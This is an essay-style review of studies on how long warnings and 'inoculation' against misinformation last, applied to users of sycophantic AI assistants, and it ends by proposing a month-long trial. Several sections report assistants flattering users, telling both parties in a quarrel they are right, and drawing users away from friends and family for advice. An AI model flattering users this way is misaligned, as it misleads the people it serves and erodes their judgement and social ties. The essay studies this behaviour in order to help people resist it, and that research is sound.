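Someone who watches a video of an assistant taking both sides of a quarrel may not have a quarrel of their own to discuss for another month. No published experiment on sycophancy warnings seems to have tested people after that long. Ibrahim and colleagues questioned participants as soon as the chat ended, and the warning banner stayed on the screen until then. Orchinik and Rand also measured opinions right after the conversation, so their study doesn't show how long the warning's protection lasted. In the studies of lessons about reliance, the longest gap was two days, between Clerc and colleagues' workshop and their test.

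The sycophancy banners had no clear effect on how right people felt even on the first day, so there was little protection that could fade. How long the effect lasts matters more for the political warnings, which worked, and for demonstrations, which researchers have hardly tested. The nearest evidence comes from misinformation research, where psychologists have retested people weeks after warning them.

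### Inoculation theory and AI failures

The psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation theory in 1961. He argued that meeting a weak argument against one's opinion prepares a person for stronger ones, just as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease by exposing it to a weakened germ. An inoculation combines a forewarning, which makes people realise that someone could sway them, with a refutation, which shows them why the coming argument fails. McGuire found that this protected opinions better than a "supportive" defence, which only gives people more reasons for what they already think.

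Researchers at Cambridge have since applied the theory to misinformation under the name prebunking. Some of their materials answer a single false claim, while others teach people to recognise a technique used in many false claims, such as emotional language. In their game *Bad News*, players spread fake news on an imaginary social network. They have also shown 90-second videos to about 5.4 million people as YouTube adverts, at roughly five cents a view.

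By this standard, the sycophancy banner was only a partial inoculation, because it warned users but gave no example and no advice on what to do. Many viral clips show an example without explaining it.

Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, argues that even a good explanation is not enough and that people have to experience AI failures first-hand. In this account, learners begin by trusting an assistant too much, suffer a failure that matters to them, and then learn which tasks they can trust it with. One of Komissarov's students asked an AI for feedback on a statistical method. The AI praised the method at length but missed a basic error that a classmate noticed immediately. From then on, the student always asked "what's wrong with this approach?" before asking for approval.

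Nobody has tested this proposal in a controlled experiment, as Komissarov acknowledges. The evidence is informal observation of a course with 57 students, without a comparison group or a validated measure of trust before and after. Komissarov already had the theory in mind and may have been more likely to notice students who fitted it.

McGuire's result doesn't show that someone has to be fooled in order to learn. Supportive and refutational defences differ in content, and a person can get either one by reading.

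Sycophancy also fits the theory poorly, because inoculation usually protects an opinion from attack, while a sycophantic assistant agrees with the opinion the person already holds. Komissarov recognises that lessons about AI would have to build a new skill instead of defending an old belief. Evidence about how long inoculation protects beliefs is therefore only a rough guide to how long that skill would last.

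### How quickly inoculation wears off

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough evidence, from five experiments with 11,759 people in total. One used a text about climate change, one used *Bad News*, and three used a short video about emotional language. Some participants received a second dose, or booster, after eight or nine days.

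In the climate experiment, participants read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans cause global warming. They then estimated the percentage of climate scientists who think humans do (the correct answer is 97%). When participants read the petition straight after the inoculation, their average estimate was 92%, compared with 80% in the control group. When they read it 29 days later, the gap between the groups was about 5 points, or 9 points for people who had reread the inoculation text in the meantime.

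The table gives each effect as Cohen's d, with the share of the immediate effect that remained.

| Inoculation | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate change | 0.74 | 0.38 (52%) | 0.28 (38%) | 0.48 (64%) |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24 (31%), not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video about emotional language (final experiment) | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 (78%) | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

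The text lost about half its effect in the first eight days, but only about a quarter of what was left over the next three weeks. Maertens and colleagues compare this pattern to the way people forget other things they have learned. The 95% interval for the effect at 29 days is wide, from 0.09 to 0.47, and a separate Bayesian analysis gave only weak evidence that any effect remained.

The video's effect seems to have lasted best, but that may be partly because of how the researchers tested it. Everyone in the final video experiment answered questions about sample posts right after watching, and Maertens and colleagues think such a test can itself act as a booster. They conclude that without a booster, the effects of both the video and the game stopped being significant within two weeks. Almost half of the people in the text and game experiments also dropped out before the 29-day test, which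 left the game experiment with too few people to detect a small remaining effect.

Playing *Bad News* is the most active of the three inoculations, yet its effect faded fastest, so these results do not favour first-hand experience. The comparison with the text is unfair, though, because the text answered one specific claim while the game covered six techniques. Maertens and colleagues cite another experiment in which both formats taught techniques, and the text's effect wore off faster than the game's.

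The boosters for the video give a better idea of what a reminder should contain. One group watched the original video again, another saw a new video that stressed the threat of misinformation without explaining the technique, and a third saw a video that explained the technique again without mentioning the threat. After 29 days, the effect was 0.25 for the repeated video, 0.26 for the threat video and 0.44 for the explanation video, compared with 0.23 without a booster. The effect in the explanation group was also larger than the original video's effect on the first day.

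Maertens and colleagues attribute lasting protection mainly to memory, because people who remembered more of an inoculation resisted misinformation better. But watching the original video again raised memory test scores at least as much as the explanation did and barely increased resistance, so people may remember a video's contents without remembering to use them.

Husk keeps posting new failures, so his TikTok followers get something like frequent boosters. If these results apply to AI, the clips should help most when they remind viewers how to spot a fault. A viewer can easily remember that ChatGPT reported a ten-minute mile after only a few seconds and still forget to question its advice.

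### A prebunk before an election

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested how well inoculation survives a major news event. In the two weeks before the 2024 US presidential election, 5,432 registered voters read an article or talked to a chatbot. Some got material that GPT-4o had prepared to refute rumours about non-citizens voting or dead people on the electoral roll, and the others got material on a neutral topic. All then read real articles that spread the rumours. At least a week later, after the election, 4,385 of them answered the questions again.

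The prebunk lowered agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10. At the follow-up the difference was 0.20 points (95% interval roughly 0.05 to 0.35), or about 63% of the original effect. The two estimates are close enough that the effect may not have faded at all. The prebunk also lowered agreement with rumours on the topic that a participant's material had not covered, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later.

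The prebunk also raised confidence in the national election by 0.16 points, but by the follow-up the gain had shrunk to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant. In the meantime, the confidence of Republicans, whose candidate had won, had risen by several times the size of the gain. A new version of ChatGPT could similarly hide the effect of a warning about sycophancy if it made everyone much more or less trusting between two tests.

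Linegar and colleagues found no clear difference between the article and the chatbot, but the comparison is imprecise because only about one person in nine read the article. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a study in three countries, suggests that the effects of interactive formats may fade faster. At first, a chatbot that corrected false claims improved people's judgement more than links or a fixed text did. When people judged claims without help a week later, the chatbot had lost some of its lead in two of the countries.

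In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation designed to prompt reflection raised people's intellectual humility by 0.41 standard deviations, and the effect was just as large 14 days later. If people who recognise that they may be wrong are harder to flatter, such a conversation might protect users from flattery for longer than a warning about the assistant would, but the experiment did not test this.

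### Avoiding a source and resisting it

A warning can keep people away from a bad source or help them resist its claims. Chun, Durbin and colleagues measured both effects in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*. They gave half of 3,007 Americans a text that used the tobacco industry's campaigns to explain "fake experts", people who sound qualified but lack expertise in the subject. Participants then chose which of four headlines they would read on climate change and on genetically modified food, and rated how accurate the headlines were. Finally, they read a misleading article on one of the two subjects.

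The share of people who chose a headline with a real expert rose from 63.6% to 73.4% for climate and from 57.3% to 61.3% for genetically modified food. The inoculation worked mainly by putting people off headlines with fake experts, and it didn't make the reliable headlines more attractive in general. It even made people slightly less willing to read a headline in which 90 Nobel laureates said modified food was safe, which is a small example of under-reliance.

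People who went on to read the misleading article became less accurate about its subject, and the inoculation did not clearly stop this. It may have prevented around 40% of the loss of accuracy, but the estimates are so imprecise that it could have prevented all of it or none. Chun and colleagues have good evidence that inoculation changed what people wanted to read, but their evidence on whether it protected beliefs is inconclusive.

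The sycophancy banners produced a similar pattern, so perhaps warnings do more to make people avoid an assistant than to help them resist it. Both experiments lasted a single session and relied on what people said they would do, so neither shows whether anyone stayed away a week later.

Recognising manipulation may not be enough to resist it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 7,286 people in which inoculation made participants better at identifying emotional manipulation, but they got better at telling true claims from false ones only when a separate prompt also reminded them to think about accuracy. It also cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments in which inoculation generally improved people's judgement without making them distrust everything.

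### What weeks of use do

People keep using an assistant while the effect of a warning fades. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* describes a study that assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant were supposed to discuss personal matters with it 12 times over three weeks, and 84% completed every session. The topics involved doubtful decisions, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, where uncritical support could do harm.

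Participants with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood by it as the weeks went on, although it remembered nothing from earlier chats. This counts against Kelsey Piper's suggestion that people come to hate constant flattery. Compared with users of the neutral assistant, they also came 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring the assistant over friends and family for advice. Most of this shift appeared early in the study. They rated their satisfaction with their real social contacts at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

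Both effects are small, about 0.2 standard deviations, and some expected harms did not appear. The sycophantic assistant did not clearly make people spend less time with others, feel more certain than the neutral group did, or become less intellectually humble. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with the sycophantic assistant were no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict than those who talked to a neutral one.

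None of the groups saw a warning, so the study can't show whether one would have slowed the shift towards the assistant. It does suggest that experience alone doesn't put people off flattery within three weeks.

*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) analyses how people's questions changed during a three-week study of sycophantic, balanced and challenging assistants. People using the sycophantic assistant increasingly asked it to interpret them and their relationships. The trend was statistically significant only in that group, but a direct comparison found no difference between the trends in the three groups (p = 0.99). These results therefore do not show that flattery caused the increase.

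Even an accurate assistant might make people less careful. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 67 people attended three sessions over four weeks and judged whether news headlines and pictures were real or fake. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed the same items with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items without help. The chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it.

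People's accuracy on the new items after the chat was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session, nearly all because they missed more fakes. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* presents this as evidence that people got worse at detecting misinformation on their own. Their judgements before each chat are a better measure of that, because tiredness or having just relied on the chatbot could not have affected them. The accuracy of those earlier judgements fell by 6.8 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7.

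Rani and colleagues also had no group that did the task without AI for four weeks, so they cannot rule out that the later items were harder or that people lost interest. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) included a comparison group without AI in its experiments on arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who had used AI and then lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

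Together these studies make it plausible that habits that grow stronger through use reduce the effect of a single warning, but none of them measured both the habits and the warning's effect.

### The missing trial

An experiment that followed people for a month after a demonstration could settle much of this. Researchers would recruit people who already ask an assistant for personal advice and assign them at random to one of five groups:

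- A control group would watch a video about something else, such as the history of AI.
- A second group would watch a viral failure that has nothing to do with advice, such as Husk's mile run.
- A third would watch an assistant tell two flatmates in turn that each is right about an unpaid bill. The video would then explain how to ask for the other side's case.
- A fourth would describe a quarrel of their own to an assistant from both sides and compare the replies, which would test Komissarov's claim about first-hand experience.
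- A fifth would watch the flatmates video and get a short reminder of its explanation ten days later.

Researchers would test some people from each group on the first day, others after ten days and the rest after thirty. Each person would take the test only once, because the test might act as a booster. In the test, people would read accounts of disputes and imagine themselves as one of those involved, and an assistant would always tell them they were right. Independent readers would already have agreed that the person whose role they took was at fault in half of the disputes and had behaved well in the others.

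The first half would measure over-reliance and the second half under-reliance. A successful demonstration would lower the first without raising the second.

The researchers would also record how people used their own assistants throughout the month, to check whether those who said they would return less often did. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) suggests this is feasible. In that trial, people gave up AI for a time, and 172 of them shared data about their use. They were still using AI less two weeks after they could start again. Giving up AI is a far stronger treatment than watching a video, so a demonstration would probably change people's habits less.

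Researchers in the new trial would need to know how often people asked for personal advice, as well as how often they opened the app, to see whether any distrust had spread to other uses. That would require participants to let software sort their conversations by subject, and many would probably refuse.

The trial would have to be large. If a demonstration had an immediate effect of 0.30 standard deviations, like the video about emotional language, researchers would need about 175 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it on the first day. If only 38% of the effect remained after a month, as with the climate text, they would need about 1,200 per group for the same chance at thirty days. With almost half of participants dropping out, they would have to recruit about 2,300 per group for that test alone.

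Recruiting the groups over the same weeks would spread the effect of any new model evenly among them. The researchers would also have to record which version of the model each person used. An AI company could run the trial more cheaply than a university, since it already has usage records and regularly tests changes on random groups of users. But if the most effective demonstration also made people use the product less, the company would have a reason not to publish the result.
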